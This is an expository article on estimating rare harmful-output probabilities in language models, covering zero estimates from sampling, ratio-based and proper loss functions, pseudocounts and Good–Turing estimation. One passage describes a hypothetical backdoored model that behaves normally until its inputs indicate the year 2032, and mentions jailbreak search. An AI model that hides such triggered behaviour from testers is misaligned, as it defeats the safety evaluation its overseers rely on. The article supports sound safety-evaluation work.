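# Zero Estimates and the Cost of Underestimating Catastrophic Probabilities

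## Why sampling returns zero for rare events

Low-probability estimation means estimating the chance of an event too rare to turn up in testing. Engineers and statisticians have long worked on this problem, and researchers have more recently taken it up for language models, the systems behind chatbots, which extend a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A developer may want to know how often a model would give a harmful answer when the true rate is something like once in a hundred million uses.

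Sampling estimates an event's probability by running the model many times and reporting the fraction of runs in which the event occurred. For events that are rare relative to the number of runs, that fraction is nearly always exactly zero. A zero estimate is a reported probability of exactly zero for an event that can happen. It cannot be plotted on the logarithmic scales people use to compare small probabilities, and anyone who takes it literally will treat a possible disaster as impossible.

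### The task

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the problem out formally. It starts from a model, a probability distribution over inputs, and a yes-or-no test that marks some outputs as unwanted. The quantity of interest is p, the chance that an input drawn at random from the distribution leads to an output that the test marks. An estimate of p has the letter q. (Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the two letters the other way round.)

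The test for an event can be simple or elaborate. Wu and Hilton tested whether the model's top choice was one particular token, and they used small models so that they could measure the true p by brute force. *Low probability estimation*, a later talk by Hilton (2025), gives the token "tree" as an example. A second model can also judge the output. For example, "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 ends its reply with "yes" when shown the output and asked whether it contains bugs.

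All three ingredients determine p, so the same model has a different p under different inputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) similarly argues that in safety tests generally, a harm rate depends as much on the method of provoking harm and the scoring rule as on the model. Studies also differ in their source of randomness. Wu and Hilton's models always give the same output for the same input, so the randomness comes from the inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes a prompt and estimates the chance that a randomly sampled answer is harmful. Hilton regards the difference as unimportant because the random bits can be treated as part of the input, and the arithmetic below is the same either way.

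Rare failures matter partly because of scale. People send language models billions of queries a day, and Parulekar and Liu write that at large scale low-probability events can become "eventual certainties". Angell and colleagues give an example: a million queries a day, each with a chance of 10⁻⁶ of a harmful output, lead on average to one harmful output a day. (Their footnote also puts the chance of at least one at roughly 1, but that shortcut works only when the expected number is small. The chance on any given day is 1 − e^(−1), about 63%.)

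A small p under the test inputs also does not guarantee a small p in use, because inputs change. Wu and Hilton stress that events which almost never occur in training can become much more common in deployment, especially when someone searches for prompts that cause them, as people who write jailbreaks do.

### What naive sampling reports

Naive sampling means running n independent trials and reporting q = k/n, where k is the number of trials in which the event occurred. Each trial misses the event with probability 1 − p. The trials are independent, so all n miss it with probability

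(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The product np is the expected number of events, so the chance of seeing none depends only on that number. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) expresses the same fact as a rate of one hit per 1/p ordinary runs.

Wu and Hilton allowed each of their estimation methods 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. With that budget, naive sampling does as follows:

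| True probability p | Expected events in 65,536 trials | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 | 0.14% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 52% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 | 94% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | 99.3% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 99.99% |

Wu and Hilton chose the budget so that naive sampling would almost never give a positive estimate for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. This holds for most of the range, but at 10⁻⁵ naive sampling produces at least one event nearly half the time.

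When p is well below 1/n, sampling almost always returns zero. The chance of seeing nothing is 99.9993% at p = 10⁻¹⁰, and within one part in a thousand trillion of 100% at p = 10⁻²⁰. A zero therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one value to the other, even though they differ by a factor of ten billion.

Kaur measures how quickly this loss of information sets in. Suppose a test uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, to compare a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate of 1 in 2,000. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so it should cut the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. For rates a hundred times smaller, the same result leaves the odds almost unchanged.

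More trials help, but the number needed grows as 1/p. A 50% chance of seeing at least one event takes about 0.69/p trials, or about 690 million for p = 10⁻⁹. Hilton gives the example of a billion runs, which would still leave a 37% chance of never seeing a one-in-a-billion event. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) call direct sampling highly inefficient for rare failures. Their method periodically shifts sampling towards partly written outputs that look more likely to end in the event.

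The rare nonzero estimates are also far off. If an event with p = 10⁻⁹ occurs once in 65,536 trials, naive sampling gives an estimate of 1/65,536, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly 15,000 times too high. This happens about once in 15,000 repetitions of the whole test. The many zeros and the occasional huge overestimate average out to exactly p, so statisticians call the method unbiased.

### Why an unbiased estimate must report zero

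One might hope for a cleverer formula that is still right on average but gives a positive number after a clean run. No such formula exists. Suppose a method reports T(k) after k events in n trials, and its average report equals p for every possible p:

Σ T(k) · C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) = p,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k events among n trials. Now let p shrink towards 0: every term with k ≥ 1 vanishes, the k = 0 term tends to T(0), and the right-hand side tends to 0, so T(0) = 0.

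A method that reports a positive number c when a run has no events overestimates on average when the true probability p is small enough, and its average report approaches c as p approaches 0. Any method that replaces the zero estimate using only the event count has this bias. The bias may be worth accepting, because being right on average over many hypothetical repetitions is of little use to someone who will run the test once, see no events and act on the result.

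*Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) restates the more general classical theorem behind the proof. From m trials, one can estimate a function of the probability p without bias only if the function is a polynomial in p of degree at most m. The best unbiased estimate of p itself is the count divided by m. But ln p is not a polynomial, so no formula based on a fixed number of trials can estimate it without bias.

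The proof assumes that the tester fixes n in advance. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) studies the alternative, which goes back to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in 1945, of drawing until a chosen number r of events has occurred. If that takes N draws and r is at least 2, then (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p and is never zero. But this method takes r/p draws on average, which is two billion for r = 2 and p = 10⁻⁹, and the sampling never stops if the event is impossible.

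### Different kinds of zero

So far, a zero has meant that the tester drew n inputs from the distribution of interest and none produced the event. The size of n limits how large p can plausibly be, and the rule of three gives that limit.

Importance sampling, the standard way to reach events that naive sampling misses, can also return zero. It samples from a different distribution in which the event is common, then weights each hit to correct for the change. A hit on an input that is a thousand times more common in the new distribution than in the original counts as a thousandth of a hit. The average is again unbiased, but it is exactly zero if no sampled input triggers the event. Parulekar and Liu found that Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest events.

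A search may fail because a triggering input is hard to find rather than because the event is rare. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. No search will find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Hilton's talk describes a case closer to safety work, in which a model behaves normally until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. To trigger the change, a tester would have to forge documents from 2032 in which a capable model could find no inconsistency. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, gives such cases as a reason to develop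 methods that need no triggering input.

A failed search is stronger evidence of safety when the search is much more likely to succeed against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed search cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting equally strong evidence in the earlier comparison of 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 2,000 would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts. If the search succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. These rates are hypothetical, and testers seldom know the rates for a real search, which makes a zero from a failed search harder to interpret than a zero count.

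Some methods return zero by design. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimated the failure rates of image classifiers and other networks by breaking a rare failure into a series of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities. If the failure were impossible, the procedure would never end, so they stop it and return 0 once the running product falls below a chosen threshold. That zero means the failure rate is probably below the threshold, so it is useful only to readers who know the threshold.

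Finally, there is the true zero, an event that cannot happen. Only a proof can establish one, and for language models such a proof is sometimes possible. A model's last layer holds a row of numbers for each token and scores the token by multiplying that row with the model's internal state. If one token's row is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never be strictly the highest. A model that always picks the top-scoring token will never output it, whatever the input. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for such tokens in 150 public models. For each token, they first ran a quick search for an internal state that gives it the highest score. Because a failed search doesn't prove that a token is impossible, they checked the remaining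 tokens with linear programming, an exact method that either finds such a state or proves that there is none. Thirteen models, all translation systems, had impossible tokens.

Rounding a model's weights to save memory can create more silenced tokens, which no internal state can give the highest score. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, found none in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, at full precision, and between 160 and 284 after rounding to 8 bits. He distinguishes these from tokens that merely failed to appear. With a different rounding scheme, which typically leaves the last layer unchanged, a model no longer produced 1,842 kinds of token that it had produced before on the same 500 documents, but that zero count doesn't prove it would never produce them on other documents. Even a token that some internal state would give the highest score may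 never appear, because no real input may lead to that state.

### Two jobs for an estimate

People want estimates of small probabilities for two different jobs, and a zero does different damage in each.

The first is scoring an estimator, where a researcher picks events whose true p is known and checks how close a method that needs little compute comes to it. Wu and Hilton got the true values from 2³², about 4.3 billion, random samples for each input distribution, then graded methods that had 65,536 runs each. A zero is a problem for the grading formula, so they adjusted each method's outputs, zeros included, with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in deployment, where estimating them is the whole problem.

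The second job is to estimate an unknown p for someone who has to decide whether to release a model or what precautions to take. There are no true values to fit a curve to, and the decision-maker cannot check how far off the estimate was unless the failure occurs. If the estimate is zero, the calculated expected loss is also zero, however many times the model is used and however much harm a failure would cause.

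The precision required also depends on what the estimate is for. In *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) give the example of losing the first hundred bets on a slot machine. The win rate is probably below 1%, but it could be 0.1%, 0.01% or zero. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to keep playing, because the expected winnings are tiny in every case, but it is enormous for someone estimating the logarithm of the win rate. When a rare catastrophe could occur in a widely used model, the decision-maker needs the finer distinction too, because the number of uses is so large. Over a billion uses, p = 10⁻⁹ means about one expected catastrophe and p = 10⁻¹² about a thousandth of one, yet a test of 65,536 trials will almost certainly give an estimate of zero for both.

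## What a zero estimate does to a loss function

Researchers score an estimator with a loss function, a formula that turns the true probability p and the estimate q into a penalty. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and larger for worse ones. Researchers average each estimator's losses over many test events and rank the estimator with the lowest average first. When the probabilities are tiny, the choice of formula can change which estimator ranks first, and some otherwise sensible formulas give no usable number when q is exactly zero.

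### Why squared error fails

The most familiar loss is squared error, (p − q)². *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) surveyed the 2008 volumes of leading forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology journals and found that squared error was the most popular measure overall.

Squared error is almost useless for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the range that Wu and Hilton tested. If an event has probability 10⁻⁹ and an estimator reports 10⁻⁶, the estimate is a thousand times too high, and its squared error is about 10⁻¹². An estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for an event with probability 10⁻⁵ is only 10% too high, but it has about the same squared error. The most probable events therefore dominate an average over many events, which is why Wu and Hilton chose a different loss.

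A zero estimate also does well under squared error. When the true probability is p, reporting zero gives a loss of p² and reporting a positive q gives a loss of (p − q)², so zero scores better than any estimate more than twice the truth. Jewson (2018) makes this complaint in *The problem with the Brier score* about the version of squared error that weather forecasters use, which compares a forecast with 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than 1 in 400. Jewson considers the zero a failure and 1 in 400 a reasonably good attempt, and suggests that people judge small probabilities by ratios, not differences.

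Dividing the error by the truth does not solve the problem. The absolute percentage error, |p − q|/p, treats common and rare events alike, but it is always exactly 1 for a zero estimate and larger for any estimate more than twice the truth. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset whose value averaged about 1. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and reported the correct mean each day. Another always said 0.05 and had an average percentage error about 18 times smaller than the first. A forecaster who exploited the measure by always saying 10⁻¹⁰ had an average error more than 10,000 times smaller than either of theirs.

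### Losses that depend on the ratio

Log-space squared error compares the logarithms of the two probabilities:

(ln p − ln q)² = (ln(p/q))².

Itakura–Saito loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Fumitada Itakura and Shuzo Saito devised the original measure in the 1960s at NTT, the Japanese telephone company, to compare a signal's spectrum with an approximation of it. Wu and Hilton adapted it to rare outputs of language models. Economists call the same loss QLIKE. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes it as a regular choice for evaluating forecasts of variance, the usual measure of how much a price fluctuates. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) uses it to train reinforcement learning systems that avoid risk.

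In both formulas, p and q appear only as the ratio p/q, so multiplying p and q by the same number does not change the loss. The table compares the three losses.

| True p | Estimate q | Error | Squared error | Log-space squared error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% too high | 10⁻¹² | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times too high | 10⁻¹² | 47.7 | 5.9 |
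| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 times too low | 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7 | 992 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 1,000 times too low | 10⁻¹⁸ | 47.7 | 992 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 | | 10⁻¹⁰ | infinite | infinite |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 | | 10⁻¹⁸ | infinite | infinite |

Squared error penalizes an estimate of zero almost exactly as much as one that is a thousand times too low. For an estimate a thousand times too low, squared error is 100 million times larger at p = 10⁻⁵ than at p = 10⁻⁹, while either ratio loss gives the same penalty at both. Itakura–Saito loss also penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

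### Infinite loss at zero

As q shrinks towards zero with p fixed, the ratio p/q and its logarithm both grow without limit, so both ratio losses are infinite at q = 0. The losses grow at very different rates. For p = 10⁻⁹ and q = 10⁻³⁰⁰, log-space squared error is about 449,000 and Itakura–Saito loss is about 10²⁹¹.

This has an odd consequence for naive sampling. Its expected loss is the sum, over every possible count k, of the chance of getting k events in n trials times the loss from reporting k/n. The k = 0 term is

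(1 − p)^n × ∞,

which is infinite whenever p is less than 1, however small the chance in front. Take an event with p = 0.01, which 65,536 trials measure very well. The chance of seeing no events is about 1 in 10²⁸⁶, so nobody will ever see it happen, and the expected loss is still infinite. The same holds for importance sampling, if it has any chance of missing the event in every draw.

The true probability must also be positive. A token with p = 10⁻⁹ has about a 1.4% chance of never appearing in Wu and Hilton's 2³² reference samples, which would make its measured probability zero. They avoided this problem by testing only tokens whose measured probability was at least 10⁻⁹.

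### Proper losses

The two ratio losses also favor different forecasts from someone who is unsure of p. A loss is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about p. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a more general definition, in which a rule is proper if forecasters can do no better on average than to report the probability distribution they believe. When the forecast is a single small probability, the mean is the natural target because it equals the forecaster's probability that the next trial will produce the event. Multiplying it by the number of trials gives the expected number of events.

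To see that Itakura–Saito loss is proper, write μ for the mean of the forecaster's beliefs about p and E[ln p] for the mean of ln p. The expected loss from reporting q is

μ/q + ln q − E[ln p] − 1.

Only the first two terms depend on q, and their derivative is (q − μ)/q². This is negative when q is below μ and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at q = μ.

For log-space squared error, the expected loss is the mean of (ln p − ln q)². Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, so the best report satisfies ln q = E[ln p]. This makes q the geometric mean of the forecaster's beliefs about p, which is below the ordinary mean whenever the forecaster is uncertain about p, so log-space squared error is not proper.

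Suppose a forecaster thinks that p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The ordinary mean is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the geometric mean is √(10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁹) = 10⁻⁷. The expected losses are:

| Report | Expected Itakura–Saito loss | Expected log-space squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 | 36.5 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 49.0 | 21.2 |

Over a billion uses, the event would happen about 10,000 times if p = 10⁻⁵ and about once if p = 10⁻⁹, so the forecaster should expect about 5,000 events. Someone who took the geometric mean at face value would expect 100. The geometric mean is still a fair summary in one sense, because it is wrong by a factor of 100 whichever value is true, while the ordinary mean is wrong by a factor of 2 or 5,000. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, points out that a loss that rewards something other than the mean is valid as long as its user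 wants that other quantity. Someone planning for the number of catastrophes wants the mean.

Properness matters even when researchers treat p as known, because they usually measured it by sampling. Parulekar and Liu calculate that at p = 10⁻⁹ the 2³² reference samples contain only about four events, which gives the "true" probability a relative standard error of about 48%. Patton studied the same problem in finance, where an asset's true variance can't be observed and forecasters use a noisy stand-in, such as the square of one day's return. If the stand-in is right on average, the noise does not change how Itakura–Saito loss ranks forecasts in expectation, but it can change the ranking under log-space squared error. When returns follow a normal distribution and the stand-in is one day's squared return, the forecast with the lowest expected log-space squared error is only about 28% of the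 true variance. With about four events, the best report under this loss is roughly 11% too low, leaving out reference samples with no events.

Many other losses are proper. Gneiting gives the classical result, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, that under mild conditions the mean is the best report exactly when the loss has the form

φ(p) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(p − q)

for some convex function φ. Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error, and φ(x) = −ln x gives Itakura–Saito loss. Patton proved that, among smooth losses of this kind, Itakura–Saito loss is the only one that depends solely on the ratio of truth to forecast, apart from constants that do not affect any ranking. Anyone who wants a smooth loss with both properties therefore has to accept an infinite penalty at zero. Parulekar and Liu's shifted-power loss stays finite by giving up exact dependence on the ratio.

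### Does a zero deserve an infinite penalty?

Jewson writes that forecasts of 0 or 1 "get the worst possible score, as they should", because nobody can be completely certain. Properness supports the same conclusion. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an event is 99% likely to be impossible and otherwise has p = 10⁻⁵. The mean of those beliefs is 10⁻⁷. It could be zero only if the forecaster were sure that the event cannot happen, and 65,536 trials without the event do not justify that certainty.

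The ordinary logarithmic score, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits to a 1952 proposal by the statistician I. J. Good, gives the same result. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of zero for an event that occurs scores minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers the score suitable when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, because the harsh penalty encourages forecasters to think carefully before giving a tiny number. Gneiting and Raftery's definition of a regular score for categories, such as whether an event happens, allows a score of minus infinity only when the forecast probability is zero.

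However, the logarithmic score delivers this penalty only if the event occurs. Jewson's claim that certain forecasts always get the worst score is not quite right, since a forecast of zero gets a perfect score on any sample without an event. For p = 10⁻⁹ and 65,536 trials, that happens 99.99% of the time, so a tester would almost never see the infinite penalty, even though the expected score is minus infinity. The logarithmic score also penalizes nonzero underestimates of rare events very lightly. Reporting 10⁻¹² when p = 10⁻⁹ adds only about 6 × 10⁻⁹ to the expected penalty per trial. Itakura–Saito loss penalizes a zero every time because it compares the estimate with p directly, whether or not the event occurs.

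Parulekar and Liu treat the infinite value as a defect and require any loss used to score rare-event estimators to be finite at zero. One argument for their view is that a reader who knows n can tell that a zero count is compatible with a range of small probabilities, so an estimate of zero is not a claim that the event is impossible. Another is that acting on a wrong zero does finite harm. If a model with p = 10⁻⁹ handles a million queries, the expected number of failures is 0.001, so an infinite penalty is far out of proportion.

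The reply to the argument about cost is that people usually have to choose a loss function before they know the stakes. Jewson distinguishes users who can specify their decision in advance, and can measure how well each forecast serves it, from users who cannot yet describe the decisions they will have to make. Any positive estimate justifies precautions once the stakes are high enough, but a zero never does. When the stakes have no upper limit, neither does the possible loss from a mistaken zero.

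An infinite penalty is defensible for a person who sincerely says that a possible event is impossible, but it is much harder to defend for a sampling method, whose zeros reflect a limited number of samples rather than a belief.

### Comparing estimators

A researcher cannot use average loss to choose between two methods when both losses are infinite. Suppose that estimator A is within 10% of the truth on 255 of 256 tokens and returns zero for the last one, while estimator B returns zero for all 256. Both have an infinite average loss, and both score worse than a program that ignores the model and always answers 10⁻⁷, which is within a factor of 100 of any true probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Taking more samples doesn't lower the expected loss of naive sampling either, which is infinite with ten trials and with ten billion.

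Leaving the zeros out of the average makes things worse. An importance sampling method that fails on the rarest tokens would then be scored only on the easier ones, and could score better than a method that gave a rough estimate for every token.

Replacing each zero with a small positive number makes the average loss finite, but the average then depends on the number chosen. For p = 10⁻⁹, replacing zero with 10⁻¹² gives a log-space squared error of 48, and replacing it with 10⁻²⁰ gives 642. Under Itakura–Saito loss, the values are 992 and about 10¹¹.

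A floor can also make a logarithmic score improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, shows this for a score that raises the forecast probability of the actual outcome to 0.001 if it was lower. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 10⁻⁹. If the event happens, reporting 10⁻⁹ and reporting zero get the same score, because the floor applies to both. If it does not happen, reporting zero gets a slightly better score. The floor prevents infinite penalties, but it makes zero the best report for every event with a probability below 0.001.

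Wu and Hilton's fitted curve turns each output x into ax^c + b, with a, b and c chosen to minimize the loss, so every zero becomes b. They represented naive sampling by the best single constant, which gave a method that returned only zeros a respectable finite score. Under Itakura–Saito loss, this constant is the ordinary mean of the tokens' true probabilities, and its average loss is the logarithm of the ratio of their ordinary mean to their geometric mean. The measured loss averaged between 2.5 and 2.6 across the three model sizes, so the ordinary mean was typically 12 to 14 times the geometric mean.

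## Adding a small count: pseudocounts and priors

Wu and Hilton could fit a replacement for zero because they knew the true probabilities. A tester who does not know them can instead add small imaginary counts to the real ones before dividing. After k events in n trials, the estimate is

q = (k + a)/(n + a + b),

where a is the pseudocount of events and b is the pseudocount of trials without the event. The estimate is positive whenever a is, even if k = 0.

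### The formula as an average of beliefs

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the tester's beliefs about p before the test (the prior) form a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and whose mean is a/(a + b). The chance of seeing k events in n trials is proportional to p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so the beliefs after the test (the posterior) have a density proportional to

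p^(k + a − 1) · (1 − p)^(n − k + b − 1).

If the prior is Beta(a, b) and k events occur in n trials, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (k + a)/(n + a + b). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret the prior as equivalent to having already seen a events in a + b trials.

The best-known choice is a = b = 1, which makes every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely in advance. *Minimax Optimal Bayes Mixtures for Memoryless Sources* traces it to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who calculated the chance of another sunrise after k in a row as (k + 1)/(k + 2). The general version, (k + 1)/(n + 2), is called Laplace's rule of succession. The other common choice, a = b = 1/2, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys prior, and information theorists call the resulting estimate the Krichevsky–Trofimov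 rule.

With 65,536 trials and no events, Laplace's rule gives 1/65,538, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule gives 0.5/65,537, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, these estimates are too high by factors of about 15,000 and 7,600.

Both estimates are posterior means, so they are the best reports under Itakura–Saito loss for someone who holds the corresponding prior. Under squared error in log space, the best report is instead the posterior geometric mean, which is about 0.56/n for Laplace's prior and 0.14/n for the Jeffreys prior. The two estimates then differ by a factor of four instead of two.

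### What a clean test contributes

When k = 0 and both pseudocounts are small compared with n, the estimate is very nearly a/n, so the prior sets the numerator and the data affect only the denominator. Doubling the number of clean trials halves the estimate, whether the true probability is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻²⁰. To report 10⁻⁹ after 65,536 clean trials, a tester would need a = 0.000066, and the test results could not justify that choice over any other small number.

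Here the choice between two vague priors changes the answer in direct proportion to a, whereas it hardly matters in most problems with plenty of data. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such an analysis cannot be considered objective. They also note that the usual vague priors put half their weight on values of p above 0.5, which almost nobody believes about a rare failure. The uniform prior gives only a 1 in 100,000 chance that p is below 10⁻⁵, and the Jeffreys prior about 0.2%, but someone testing for one-in-a-billion failures would think such small values much more likely.

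The pseudocount also determines how much the estimate rises after the first event. The naive estimate jumps from 0 to 1/n, which *First time seeing a rare event* calls an infinite relative increase. With a pseudocount of a, the estimate grows by a factor of (1 + a)/a, so Laplace's estimate doubles, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate triples, and a tester who had chosen a = 0.000066 would have to raise the estimate 15,000-fold.

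### A pseudocount of zero

Setting a = b = 0 makes the estimate zero again. The prior density is then proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is close to 1/p for small p, so the range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ gets almost the same weight as the range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. There are infinitely many such ranges between any positive number and zero, so the total weight is infinite and no constant can scale it to 1.

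A test that produces at least one event and at least one trial without the event repairs the problem. The posterior is then an ordinary Beta distribution with mean k/n, the naive estimate. After a test with no events, however, the density is proportional to (1 − p)^(n − 1)/p, which still has infinite weight near zero. Suppose the tester cuts the distribution off at some tiny probability ε. Its mean is then approximately

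1/(n · (ln(1/ε) − ln n − 0.58)).

With 65,536 trials, a cutoff of 10⁻²⁰ gives a mean of 4.4 × 10⁻⁷, and a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gives 7.0 × 10⁻⁸. The mean falls towards zero as the cutoff does, but very slowly.

### The best pseudocount under logarithmic loss

Information theorists have looked for the best pseudocount because a good forecast of the next symbol in a message is also a good way to compress the message. They measure a forecast by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) loss,

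p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the expected logarithmic penalty on the next trial, minus the penalty for a forecaster who knew p. They average this over the possible results of a test and look for the rule that does best at the least favorable p.

*How to Achieve Minimax Expected Kullback-Leibler Distance from an Unknown Finite Distribution* (Braess et al., 2002) gives the worst-case expected Kullback-Leibler distance for Laplace's rule. With two outcomes and n observations, it is ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)), or about 1/n. A pseudocount near one half roughly halves this distance. Krichevskiy (1998) found in *Laplace's law of succession and universal encoding* that the best value is about 0.50922.

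In *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026) explain where the pseudocount 0.50922 comes from. If the event is impossible, a rule with pseudocount a still gives it a probability of about a/n, which adds a penalty of about a/n per trial. A smaller pseudocount reduces that penalty but makes the forecast worse when p is around 1/n, where the event is often absent from the tests but still sometimes happens. The two penalties are equal at 0.50922, where the worst-case penalty is about 0.509/n.

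A rule can do slightly better if its pseudocounts change with k. *Bernstein polynomials and learning theory* (Braess and Sauer, 2004) gives one whose worst-case cost approaches 1/(2n), which no rule can beat. *The asymptotic minimax risk for the estimation of constrained binomial and multinomial probabilities* (Braess and Dette, 2004) gives its estimates as 0.5/(n + 5/4) after no events, 2/(n + 7/4) after one event and (k + 3/4)/(n + 3/2) for most larger counts, with mirror-image values when the event happens almost every time. *Doubly-Competitive Distribution Estimation* describes the rule as a variant of adding 3/4, but after no events it adds only 1/2, so with 65,536 trials it gives the same 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ as the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule.

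These results are of little use for events with p = 10⁻⁹. At that p, the KL loss of Laplace's estimate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 2,600 times the loss of reporting 10⁻¹², even though 10⁻¹² is a thousand times too low. A tester who expected such events and cared only about KL loss would choose a pseudocount far below one half. Braess and Dette proved that knowing p lies within a fixed narrower range does not lower the 1/(2n) limit, but their proof concerns the limit as n grows without bound. With 65,536 trials, someone who knew that p was at most 10⁻⁹ could report 10⁻⁹ and have a KL loss of at most 10⁻⁹.

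The pseudocount still cannot be zero. *Instance-Specific Sharp Convergence Rate of the Add-λ Estimator via Feature Space Decomposition* (Shang, 2026) showed that as the pseudocount a shrinks, the expected KL loss grows like ln(1/a) times the average total probability of the outcomes the test missed. For p = 10⁻⁹ and a test that almost certainly misses the event, each tenfold cut in a adds about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ to the expected loss once a is small enough.

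### Good–Turing estimation

Pseudocounts can also give unseen outcomes too much probability when a test has many possible outcomes, such as the next token from a language model. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and 5,000 of them appear in 65,536 draws. Laplace's rule adds one to every token's count, so the 95,000 unseen tokens together get 95,000/165,536, or 57% of the probability. Orlitsky and Suresh note in *Competitive Distribution Estimation* that adding a constant is nearly optimal in the worst case but often performs poorly in practice.

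Shang works this out for Zipf distributions, in which the j-th most common outcome has probability proportional to 1/j^α. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. When α is above 1 and there are many more than n^(1/α) possible outcomes, the best pseudocount is on the order of n^(1/α) divided by the number of outcomes. With α = 1.5 and the numbers above, this is around 0.02, so a pseudocount of one is far too large.

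Good–Turing estimation doesn't require choosing a pseudocount. It uses the data to estimate the total probability of all the outputs that did not occur in the test. The estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of distinct outputs that occurred exactly once in n samples. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the method in 1953, based on his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center.

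To see why, we can set aside one of the n draws at random. Its output is missing from the other n − 1 draws exactly when that output occurred once. This is true of f₁ of the n draws, so the chance is f₁/n. Averaged over samples, f₁/n equals the chance that the nth draw gives an output not seen in the first n − 1. One more draw changes this chance little, so f₁/n is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be new.

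Suppose 20 draws of the next token produce "the" nine times, "a" five times, "my" twice, and "his", "one", "every" and "our" once each. Four tokens occurred exactly once, so Good–Turing estimates the total probability of all unseen tokens as 4/20, or 20%, while naive sampling estimates it as zero. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, splitting that 20% evenly would give each of the 99,993 unseen tokens a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. But the real split could be very uneven. "An" might have a probability of 5%, while a fragment of computer code might have 10⁻¹⁵, and f₁ doesn't help tell them apart.

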